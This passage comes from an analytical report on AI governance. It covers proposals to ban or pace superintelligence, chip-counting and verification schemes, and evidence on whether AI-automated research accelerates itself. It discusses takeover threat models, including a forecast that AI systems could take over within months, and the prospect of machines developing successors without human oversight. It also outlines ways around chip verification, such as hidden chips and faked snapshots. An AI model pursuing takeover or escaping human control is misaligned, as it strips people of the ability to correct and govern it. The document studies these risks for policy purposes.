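Jerry Kaplan, who earned a doctorate in AI in 1979 and teaches at Stanford, is much more dismissive. In October 2026 he told Lehmann that the fear of machines coming alive, realizing that people exploit them and wiping out humanity is "complete and absolute nonsense" (Lehmann, 2026, *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*). He wants the public to focus on nearer risks, such as cybersecurity and product liability. He compares a chatbot to a dog that can bark but can't bite, though he takes AI agents more seriously because they can act on their own.

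Kaplan sounds like Kaku in 2023, but Kaku also thinks self-aware robots could threaten people one day, and Kaplan rejects that idea entirely. His ridicule doesn't apply to Yudkowsky's argument, which doesn't depend on machines coming alive or resenting people.

Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), by a writer who works at OpenAI, distinguishes "weak" recursion, the long-standing practice of using AI to improve AI, from "strong" recursion, in which machines take over the development of new models with little or no practical human oversight. The writer wants laws against the strong kind, but complains that fear of runaway self-improvement leads people to condemn any use of AI to improve AI.

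Narayanan holds a similar view. In September 2026, after Anthropic published figures on how much of its research its models lead, he wrote that automating tasks is not the same as automating the whole process. He expects people to keep the work that is hard to specify and so remain a bottleneck even if machines do every well-defined task. He considers this bottleneck essential for people to stay in control, and proposes that governments regulate the fully closed loop, in which machines develop their successors without people.

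## The case for preventing superintelligence by agreement

Narayanan wants governments to regulate only the fully closed loop of self-improvement. Other writers want governments to forbid superintelligence, or at least hold it back. Most of them expect an intelligence explosion if nobody intervenes, so they largely agree with Good about what the technology would do. They disagree with Vinge, who thought rivalry would defeat any ban.

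### Joy's relinquishment and Kurzweil's reply

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, became worried in 1998 after a conversation with Kurzweil. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building machines from single atoms and molecules) differ from nuclear weapons because robots and engineered germs can copy themselves, whereas a bomb explodes only once. These technologies also might require only knowledge, which anyone can copy, rather than the rare materials needed for a bomb.

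Joy saw one realistic response, which he called relinquishment. People would stop developing the most dangerous technologies and give up "certain kinds of knowledge". He admitted this would be hard to verify, because inspectors would have to tell forbidden research from ordinary commercial work. They would need access to companies' secrets on an unprecedented scale, and scientists would have to report violations even if it hurt them personally.

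In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) shared Joy's fears but thought Joy wanted to give up too much technology. Nanotechnology, for example, grows out of efforts in many industries to make things smaller, so a government cannot cancel it as a single project. Kurzweil argued that a broad ban would drive research underground and leave the expertise to terrorists and other irresponsible people. In his 2005 book, he added that only a worldwide totalitarian system could stop technological progress.

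He proposed "fine-grained" relinquishment instead, in which engineers would give up building machines that can copy themselves in the wild but continue with the rest of nanotechnology. In one design he liked, a machine could copy itself only after getting instructions from a secure central server.

Kurzweil's warning about underground research is strongest for research that needs little equipment. Inspectors would struggle to find someone making a germ in a small laboratory, but training a leading AI model takes a data center that uses as much electricity as a city, which is much harder to hide. Joy wrote that ideas, unlike uranium, don't have to be mined. Today's advocates of prevention think that advanced chips could be controlled the way uranium is.

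### A guardian machine and a vulnerable world

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel suggested that a machine could enforce the delay. In a 2011 essay, he described an "AI Nanny", a "powerful yet limited" system that would keep the planet under control while people worked out how to create a good singularity. His 2012 paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, starts from Chalmers's view that if a singularity doesn't happen, the most likely reason is that people or machines chose not to pursue it. The AI Nanny would be mildly superhuman and have surveillance powers. People could design it to delay a singularity until they understood the subject better, or to prevent one forever.

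But people would have to control the guardian too. LessWrong's *Nanny AI* cites Muehlhauser and Salamon's argument that making it safe would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of making friendly AI. If they are right, people would have to solve most of those problems before they could safely use a guardian to gain time to work on them. Joy had raised a similar objection to Drexler's proposed worldwide shield of tiny machines, fearing that it might attack the living things it was meant to protect.

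In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom examined what societies would have to give up to prevent dangerous technologies without a guardian machine. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (useful) or gray (mixed), but a black ball would be a technology that destroys civilization by default. As an example, he imagines that anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through metal between two sheets of glass. Even if only one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, thousands of people could do it.

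He hypothesizes that continued invention will eventually produce such a ball, and that civilization will then almost certainly be devastated unless it leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". He means a world where police can't reliably prevent crimes, no authority can settle the most serious disputes between states, and people have widely varying motives.

If nuclear weapons were easy to make, governments would have to stop nearly every attempt in advance to survive. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones that software monitors constantly. He doesn't recommend building this system now, and he discusses how a tyrant could abuse it. He argues that the easier a dangerous act is, the more intrusive prevention has to be. A government could stop a project that needs 100,000 special chips by watching a few hundred buildings, but it would have to watch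 everyone if the same project needed only one home computer.

### What the present proposals would do

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, published the *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably, and strong public support. The signatories include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and public figures from the American left and right.

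People could lift the ban once its two conditions were met. But the one-sentence proposal doesn't specify who would judge the consensus, how to measure public support or what would happen to a company that continued development. A ban on superintelligence itself might also take effect too late, because a developer may not know in advance which training run will produce it.

Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want to control the chips and research needed to build superintelligence. In the treaty they propose in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, countries would gather advanced chips in places that international inspectors can monitor. They suggest making it illegal to own more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without monitoring. The treaty would also ban publishing research into more efficient AI methods. They think countries should be ready to destroy a dangerous data center by force if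 another country keeps building it despite warnings.

The technical governance team at their institute turned this idea into a draft agreement in November 2025. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs using more than 10^24 calculations and allowed runs between 10^22 and 10^24 under monitoring. The upper limit is about a twentieth of what the research group Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used for GPT-4, released in 2023, so developers could not train new models close to the size of today's leading ones. People could keep using existing models that inspectors considered safe.

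Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (Nvidia chips widely used for AI) would have to be in a registered facility. An H100 working at a realistic 40% of its top speed does about 4 × 10^14 calculations a second, so 16 of them would take about five years to reach the limit. A company with 100,000 of them could reach it in seven hours. A hidden group of 16 chips would therefore be a minor problem, but a large data center would need constant inspection.

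Employees of AI companies made a milder request in the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026, which asked the United States government to support an "international effort" to "deliberately pace" AI development. *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty*, a hostile commentary in The Dossier, gives the number of signatories as more than 1,200. They included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

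In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, with colleagues, tried to give "pacing" a practical meaning. Governments would specify thresholds at which automated AI research was likely to pose severe risks. If companies crossed one, governments would give them incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to making further automation safer, or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. Fist and Khan aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh the drawbacks, but they favor preparing for it now because an unprepared government couldn't carry it out.

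The most detailed plan from inside the industry came from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its training and safety practices.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law would otherwise forbid such cooperation.
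3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The third step has four levels of increasing ambition, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*. But Amodei mainly wants to slow development rather than halt it. He thinks one or two extra years before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent them on alignment. In 2023, he considered a slowdown pointless because researchers could learn little about the danger from the weaker models of that time.

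In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposed legislation that would include a speed limit on self-improvement. After training a new leading model, a company would have to wait before using it to improve later ones. He recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic adopted one of 14 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

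The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares this to driving towards the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 to 85 kilometers an hour, when the driver ought to stop. He supposes, optimistically, that a runaway process would take six more generations of models. Waiting 14 days each time would then add at most 84 days, while waiting 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, much closer to the year or two Amodei wants. Even this overstates the delay, since the company could use its older models for research while it waited.

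The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. If Amodei would, his objection is about rivals, and better inspection could address it. If not, inspection alone will not resolve his disagreement with Yudkowsky.

### Counting and inspecting chips

Any limit on large training runs needs a way to check that others obey it. Chips are the most promising target because they are physical objects and few companies can make the best ones. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the advanced ones, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest features. Feith (2026) told a United States Senate committee that computing power is likely to be the decisive input in AI, because the leading models increasingly benefit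 from scale. He was arguing that the United States should stay ahead of China, but AI's dependence on computing power would also make a treaty easier to verify.

A full system would work roughly as follows:

1. Manufacturers report every advanced chip to a register.
2. Owners keep the chips in declared buildings, and inspectors count them.
3. Each chip regularly confirms its location.
4. Inspectors check that the chips have not carried out a forbidden training run.

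The third task is possible because signals can't travel faster than light. If a chip answers a trusted server within 10 milliseconds, it must be within 1,500 kilometers of that server. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes an American bill, the Chip Security Act, that would require location checks on exported chips within 180 days. The bill is meant to catch smugglers, but a treaty could use the same technology.

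The fourth task is harder. The New Indian Express points out that, from outside, a data center training an AI model's successor looks exactly like one answering questions about recipes. In 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit described a method in which chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were working on. The developer would give inspectors a record of the training, and the inspectors would rerun short parts of it to see whether the snapshots matched. To hide a large run, a developer would then need many unregistered chips or a way to fake snapshots.

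Nobody has shown that such a system works between rival states. Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of the AI security firm Gladstone AI, said in an interview with Shapira (*“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*) that the technology to confirm a Chinese halt with confidence doesn't exist yet. Current export rules are less ambitious than a treaty, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) says it is very difficult to verify how buyers inside China intend to use their chips. The American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* says enforcers can't effectively track AI chips at scale.

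These failures are only partly evidence against a treaty. Export officers have to find chips whose owners want to hide them, in a country whose government has little reason to help. Under a treaty, China would have agreed to admit inspectors, but the inspectors would still need to account for chips that smugglers had already moved and chips that China makes itself.

### What happens as training gets cheaper

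Even a perfect count of chips would become less useful if developers learned to train equally capable models with less computation. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of language ability had been halving about every eight months. Suppose a dangerous model would take 10^26 calculations to train today, 100 times the draft agreement's limit. The table shows how long it would be before a developer could train it within the limit.

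| The computation needed halves every | Time until the model fits under the limit |
|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.2 years |
| 8 months | 4.4 years |
| 16 months | 8.9 years |
| 3 years | 20 years |

Governments could lower the limit as methods improved, but inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller groups of chips. Eventually they would be searching ordinary offices and homes, and prevention would start to resemble Bostrom's freedom tags. The American Action Forum cites the Chinese company DeepSeek as a developer that has built highly capable models despite limited computing power.

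This is why the draft agreement restricts research as well as chips. If the ban on research lengthened the halving time from eight months to three years, the chip limit would last about 20 years instead of four. But restricting research brings back Joy's difficulty. Inspectors can't count ideas the way they count processors, and work that makes AI more efficient often looks like ordinary computer science. The chip limit would help here too, because researchers need large experiments to test many of their ideas.

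Chip verification is therefore better suited to delaying superintelligence for some years than to preventing it permanently. A delay fits the aim of both the *Statement on Superintelligence* and Amodei, which is to allow time for safety research. Chip verification is less useful to anyone who thinks people should never build superintelligence.

### Power, benefits and cheating

An authority able to stop AI research anywhere would have great power. The Dossier asks who would sit on an international committee that set the pace of research, and predicts that the letter's signatories would fill it. Established companies might welcome limits that kept out new competitors. Fist and Khan also worry that regulation could concentrate power in a few companies, and one of their tests for any policy is whether it avoids this.

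Advocates can reply that an intelligence explosion would concentrate power even more. Even in the slower ending of *AI 2027*, a small group ends up with extraordinary control. Inspectors who only count chips would have far less power than that group, especially if they came from rival countries that watched one another. This reply weakens as training gets cheaper and inspectors need access to more of private life.

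A delay also harms people who would benefit from better AI. The Dossier gives the example of telling a man with advanced cancer that a committee has banned his treatment. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, answers that people could keep using today's models, which science and business have barely begun to exploit. Using those models would reduce some of the harm, but a cure that only a more capable model could find would still come later.

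Whether an agreement to delay AI is worthwhile depends on the size of the risk. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year. If unrestricted AI would cure all cancer, which is a very generous assumption, an agreement that delayed the cure by 18 months would lead to about 15 million more deaths, or 0.2% of the world's population. Counting only lives, the agreement would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than 0.2 percentage points. Yudkowsky thinks the danger is far greater than that, while Kaplan considers the whole idea nonsense, so they would reach opposite conclusions about the agreement.

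One objection is that careful countries would stop while others cheated and continued. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work. They learn from published methods and the outputs of American models, among other things. If American companies slowed down, their Chinese rivals would have less to copy, so the United States could probably slow down for a while without losing its lead. This dependence would not protect the lead against a rival that could get ahead on its own.

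A simple example shows how much inspection an agreement needs. Suppose that two countries each gain 3 if both pause and 1 if both race, and that a country racing alone gains 4. Each is tempted to cheat. If inspectors discover the cheating in time, both countries go back to racing and the cheater gets 1. If d is the chance of discovery in time, cheating is worth 4 − 3d on average. This is less than 3 when d is above one-third, so in this example inspectors could miss almost two-thirds of violations and still deter cheating.

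If racing alone is worth 100, however, d has to be above 98%. An agreement is therefore much harder to reach if political leaders believe that whoever wins the AI race wins everything. But if they also believe that the winner has an even chance of losing control of the machine, and they value that outcome at −100, racing alone is worth nothing on average. Neither country would then want to cheat, even without inspectors.

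The New Indian Express describes a more complete model of this kind by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one of its four cases, the leader would pause but the country behind would use the pause to catch up. The newspaper puts Amodei's plan in this category because he wants to slow down while denying China advanced chips. In the model, this case ends when the country behind becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. Chip controls may make an agreement harder, since they give China a reason to build a separate chip supply outside any shared register. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Beijing dismissed the essay as a "Cold War playbook".

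### Kaku's choice and its enforcement

Kaku and the advocates of prevention agree that people can choose how AI turns out. But Kaku relies on self-policing by the industry and a common planetary culture, while the advocates think restraint will fail unless someone enforces it. As Rodriguez explains, a company that holds back loses customers, investors and researchers to its rivals, so none wants to slow down first, even if all think a slowdown would make AI safer.

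They also disagree about when to act. Kaku would install his shut-off chips when machines reach the level of monkeys. A register of chips has to exist before anyone builds a dangerous model, because unrecorded chips are hard to find once they have been sold. Jeremie and Edouard Harris expect the United States and China to reach a deal only after an AI accident has killed many people, and want the means of enforcement ready by then. Yudkowsky and Soares consider waiting for such an accident a gamble, because they fear that nobody would survive the first failure.

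## Does automated AI research speed itself up?

Most proposals to slow or ban AI research assume that machines could soon do much of that research and speed it up beyond human control. Kaku gave two reasons to doubt this: nobody had shown that a machine could build a smarter copy of itself, and software might improve only in occasional leaps. Evidence up to November 2026 counts against both reasons. AI models already speed up AI research inside at least one leading company, though researchers disagree about whether the speedup can sustain itself.

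### Smarter copies and steadier software

Machines now help to design better machines, although people still direct the work. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) cites an early example, in which Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve system discovered algorithms that cut the training time of language models by 1%. Anthropic has also compared its models with human researchers at making decisions in AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. A saving of 1% is small, and Anthropic was testing its own product, but both results concern the ability that Kaku doubted.

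*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) is a theoretical model of when machines can replace human researchers, and Kaku's distinction between smarter copies and faster ones matters in it. More efficient software supplies more AI research per chip, while more capable software also shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. That share matters because abundant work on one task can't fully make up for too little on another, so research by copies that are only faster is still held back by the pace of human work.

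Software has also improved more steadily than Kaku expected. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the computation needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, about 700-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year on average. They describe the historical pace as smooth, which fits poorly with Kaku's "punctuated equilibrium". But a seven-year average could include several jumps. Researchers also usually measure software progress indirectly, as the improvement that extra computing power doesn't explain, so errors in their estimates of computing power can distort the measured pace.

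### How quickly ideas get harder to find

In Forethought's model, r is the number of times software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of cumulative research. If r is above 1, progress in the model accelerates after machines take over AI research. Economists estimate r from the history of human research.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, is the best-known evidence that research gets harder. It found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Over that period, the number of transistors doubled about 20 times while the number of researchers doubled only about four times, which implies an r of about 5. For the American economy as a whole, the paper's figures imply an r of only about 0.3. Ideas got harder to find in both cases, so that alone doesn't settle whether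 an intelligence explosion is possible.

Epoch AI's researchers applied similar methods to software in *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), comparing growth in a program's performance with growth in the research effort behind it. They estimated a value of about 1.4 for computer vision and a little below 1 for the chess program Stockfish. Whitfill and Wu call this evidence imperfect and mixed.

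Forethought's report by Eth and Davidson (2025) concludes that software alone could plausibly drive an explosion. In their later forecast, Davidson and Houlden used a median r of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They started from the computer vision figure and adjusted it, partly because the chip supply would no longer grow with the research effort. At an r of 0.4, each doubling of software efficiency would take almost three times as long as the last, and at 3.6 only about 60% as long.

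In all these software estimates, it is hard to tell whether the improvements came from hiring more researchers or from buying far more computing power, because companies did both at once. If much of the improvement came from computing power, adding millions of automated researchers to the same data centers would achieve less than the historical record suggests.

### Whether more researchers can replace chips

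Whitfill and Wu estimated how easily four companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) could replace computing power with researchers between 2014 and 2024. Economists call this measure the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. If it is below 1, the shortage eventually limits progress however many researchers there are. Whitfill and Wu think a software-only explosion is plausible in the first case but not the second.

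Their method relies on prices. Wages rose over the decade while computing power became much cheaper, so they looked at how strongly the companies responded by using more computing power per employee:

ln(computing power per employee) = σ × ln(wage / price of computing power) + a constant

This gave a σ of 2.58, which means that researchers and chips can replace each other easily.

They then considered the case where a new method has to be tested on something close to the size of a leading model, so the relevant price is that of one large experiment. Leading models grew so quickly that this price rose even though each calculation became cheaper. When they used this price, the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A value below zero is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that researchers can't replace large experiments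 at all.

Suppose researchers and computing power start out equally important, and a company gets 100 times as many researchers but no more chips. Its effective research effort rises about 35-fold if σ is 2.58 and not at all if σ is zero.

The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company for one year. They also assumed that every company's research computing was always a third of its training computing, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. If that ratio changed over the decade, both estimates could be wrong, especially the second, because it depends on the number of large experiments, which the assumption holds constant.

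As AI improves, it could learn more from small experiments than people can, which would reduce the need for large ones. But Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that software improvements have helped large models more than small ones. If this continues, automated researchers could invent methods that bring little benefit until someone builds a bigger data center.

Companies could test the bottleneck by giving randomly chosen teams different amounts of labor and computing power. As a cheaper first step, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

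### What AI does for programmers and researchers

People can misjudge how much AI speeds them up. In 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, ran a randomized trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers took 19% longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster.

Newer models do seem to make developers faster. METR's *February 2026 progress report* describes a follow-up that found a speedup, but also explains why this kind of trial no longer works well. Some developers refused to take part, or withheld tasks they expected AI to speed up, because they didn't want to work without it. This probably made the measured speedup too small. Others ran several AI agents at once, so the time spent on one task no longer measured their output well.

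Surveys avoid these problems but bring back the overconfidence that METR found in its trial. In a METR survey published in May 2026, technical workers reported producing 1.4 to 2 times as much with AI, while the system card for Claude Mythos Preview reported a gain of about four times among Anthropic's staff. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and said a staff survey in it provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of the survey's small sample and the coarseness and framing of its questions.

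Counting code gives more exact numbers, but more code may not mean more progress. Anthropic reports that each of its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. People still had to check much of it, and human review became the new bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. This is an example, within one company, of the economists' argument that the slowest task limits overall progress.

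A complete research project is a harder test. In *Why LLMs aren't scientists yet* (2026), Trehan and Chopra drew lessons from four attempts at autonomous research by AI. Cunningham and colleagues report that they found a range of weaknesses, both in taste (coming up with ideas worth pursuing) and in carrying the ideas out. Four attempts can't establish how often AI fails at research, but they suggest that the remaining obstacles go beyond writing code.

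### Claude's share of the work

Public benchmarks can show that a model is better at research tasks, but they "can't reveal the impact" on AI development itself, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic therefore created an index of the share of its research and development that its models lead, which rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. A model leads work if it completes it while people supervise only the general direction, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026). Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the figures depend partly on their judgment.

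How much a rise to 26% sped up research depends on which tasks Claude took on. If Claude did 26% of the old workload instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole workload would go about 1.35 times as fast. But if people still did the same 100 tasks a month and Claude added 35 minor ones that nobody would have paid for before, Claude would also lead 26% of the work, and the company would gain only the value of those minor tasks.

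Research can also speed up while the share that AI leads stays low. A scientist who uses Claude to write code and analyze results may work much faster while still leading the project. The index measures how much control people have handed over to AI, which matters for safety, but the pace of progress needs a separate measurement.

Anthropic had begun to publish such measurements by September. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, it estimated that AI progress had sped up by at least 1.5 times but did not claim that the pace had doubled, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

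### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November. From 12 August to 29 October, METR's researchers examined Anthropic's data on training and computing power, saw results from unreleased models and interviewed staff, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

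METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration. It estimated that AI was responsible for about 80% of it, but considered this number very uncertain. Taken at face value, Anthropic made two years of progress in one year, and AI contributed about 0.8 of the extra year. People still led the process and used AI mainly as an assistant. METR saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon", according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed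 up its own development?*

In informal polls, staff using the company's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated these quick answers as very weak evidence. Even if they were right, they would be consistent with the lower figure for the company, because making about 55% of the work 12 times as fast and leaving the rest unchanged would only double the overall speed.

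The investigation has important limits. The index consists of tasks with easily checked answers, so it may exaggerate progress on messier work. METR also warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgment on many points.

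Including unreleased models could change the conclusion. Mowshowitz notes that the public record could fit a single jump with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. Anthropic's earlier system card for Haiku 5.5 estimated a speedup of 1.7 times, and METR's figure is higher because it included newer internal models.

The report also led some experts to change their forecasts. Christiano had argued that takeoff would be gradual, with plenty of warning. According to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*, he now expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. These forecasts show how seriously experts took METR's findings, but they aren't independent measurements of the pace.

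### How strong the loop would have to be

AI could double the speed of research once, as a better microscope might, without speeding it up further, so a doubling doesn't prove that AI research can keep accelerating itself. Cunningham and colleagues therefore define self-sustaining acceleration as progress that keeps speeding up even if companies stop adding human researchers, training computation and other outside inputs.

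Their condition multiplies three quantities around the loop:

return to research × research gained from better AI × AI ability gained from better software > 1

The return to research, r, is estimated at about 1, because software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of AI ability that combines many benchmarks. If r is 1, those 4.5 points must roughly double research productivity to keep progress from slowing, a gain of about 15% per point.

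Cunningham and colleagues then estimated the actual gain. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. If engineers have since become four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff reported, each point raised productivity by about 9%. The researchers conclude that the loop is probably not yet self-sustaining but seems to be getting stronger.

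This conclusion is sensitive to r. The authors list several estimates of how quickly software efficiency has grown, which use different methods and cover different parts of the training process. The table shows how these estimates would change the result if research effort triples each year, as the authors assume.

| Growth in software efficiency each year | Implied r | Productivity gain needed per point |
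|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (small models) | 0.4 | 42% |
| 2.5 times (leading models) | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

The highest estimate, a gain of 9% per point, would be enough. But 9% is probably also too high. The authors think the fourfold figure very likely overstates the benefit, and research speeds up less than engineers do when experiments take as long as before. If AI had made engineers 1.4 to 2 times as productive, in line with METR's survey of technical workers, each point would have brought a gain of only about 2 to 4%.

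With gains that small, the loop would be about 3.5 to 7 times too weak, which is close to Naam's estimate that it must become 5 to 10 times stronger. So whether the loop seems almost strong enough or far too weak depends largely on which survey one believes.

The estimates also average over almost two years, and conditions have changed since. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that AI coding's share of the company's research computing had grown 100-fold in six months. That suggests OpenAI now finds AI much more useful in research. It also makes r harder to estimate, because research effort may now be growing much faster than it did in the past.

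Money creates another, slower feedback loop. Better models bring in more revenue and investment, which companies spend on chips and data that help produce still better models. Cunningham and colleagues leave this loop out of their estimate because it is slower than the others. It could support an acceleration that software alone couldn't sustain, but it also gives the rest of the world more influence over the pace, because other people have to build the power stations and chip factories.

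### Arguments about the next few years

Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, written in November 2026, describes four arguments behind Naam's scepticism:

1. OpenAI's data show that AI can automate only short pieces of the research process.
2. Each increase in AI ability should buy less of a speedup than the last.
3. Faster progress will require exponentially more computing power and money.
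4. The rate of AI progress has shown no sign of accelerating.

METR's investigation is strong evidence against the fourth argument, at least at Anthropic. It also weakens the first, because AI has evidently helped a great deal without taking over whole projects. The second and third remain open. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that AI progress has accelerated, but they conclude that each unit of progress now costs more and that ideas are probably getting harder to find. The history of chips shows that r can be high even as ideas get harder to find, but rising costs could still stop the acceleration if companies can no longer afford the next step.

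The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI research to follow mathematics, where models went suddenly from poor arithmetic to solving famous problems. He thinks a tireless worker who tries many promising ideas can do well in both fields. The comparison is weaker for research that depends on large experiments, because testing a new design for a leading model may take months and a large share of a company's chips, while a computer can check a formal proof with little computing power.

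Cunningham and colleagues therefore consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. AI might quickly get better at programming, mathematics and improving its own algorithms, where results are easy to check, but progress more slowly elsewhere. Reed pointed to this gap when he doubted that automated AI research would produce superintelligence in every field.

Even a narrow acceleration could be brief. Suppose that training a model has two equally expensive steps and AI can improve only one of them. Making that step free would halve the total cost, but progress would then stall until AI could improve the other. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt". Some improvements are also limited in size. For example, a program that already runs at half the maximum speed its chips allow can at most become twice as fast.

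METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the following 12 months. But it had little confidence in this finding, and its view of the likely bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

Twenty-two researchers considered the same possibility in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, published on 28 September 2026. They included Hinton, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz. According to InfoCom, they argue that full automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the few thousand people who now develop the leading models. They think years of progress might then take months or less, but accept that limits on hardware, incomplete automation or diminishing returns could prevent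 this. The paper warns of a possible self-sustaining loop but does not show that one has begun. It matters partly because some of the researchers help run the companies that might start one.

### Measurements that would show a self-sustaining loop

Rapid progress is not a reliable sign of an explosion. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that companies can make rapid progress without a self-amplifying loop, for example by buying more chips. Feedback can also become self-amplifying before progress visibly accelerates. The paper proposes a measure, similar to the reproduction rate of a disease, that compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. When this measure is above 1, each improvement produces larger effects in later generations of AI, even if the first few increases are small.

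A convincing measurement would follow several generations of models and separate the effect of better AI from that of more people and chips. If the rate of progress doubled and then stayed level, AI would have given research a single boost. If the rate kept rising with each generation while the number of people and chips stayed the same, the acceleration would be self-sustaining. A single doubling is consistent with either case, and Anthropic was still adding computing power while it happened.

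Researchers could also measure the missing quantity in Cunningham and colleagues' condition by experiment. A company could give its newest model to some randomly chosen teams and the previous model to others, then compare how much useful research they produced with the same number of chips. This would measure the benefit of a better model more directly than a poll about working with or without AI. The experiment would have to count discoveries that improve later models, because counting lines of code or completed tasks would have the same problems as the present measures.

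Outsiders would need more data to use these methods. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how quickly their software becomes more efficient, how they divide research spending among people, data, experiments and running AI models, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. The 22 researchers want governments to require reports on several similar figures, including the pace of progress and the use of AI in important research decisions. Such reports would let governments check whether automated research is speeding up progress.

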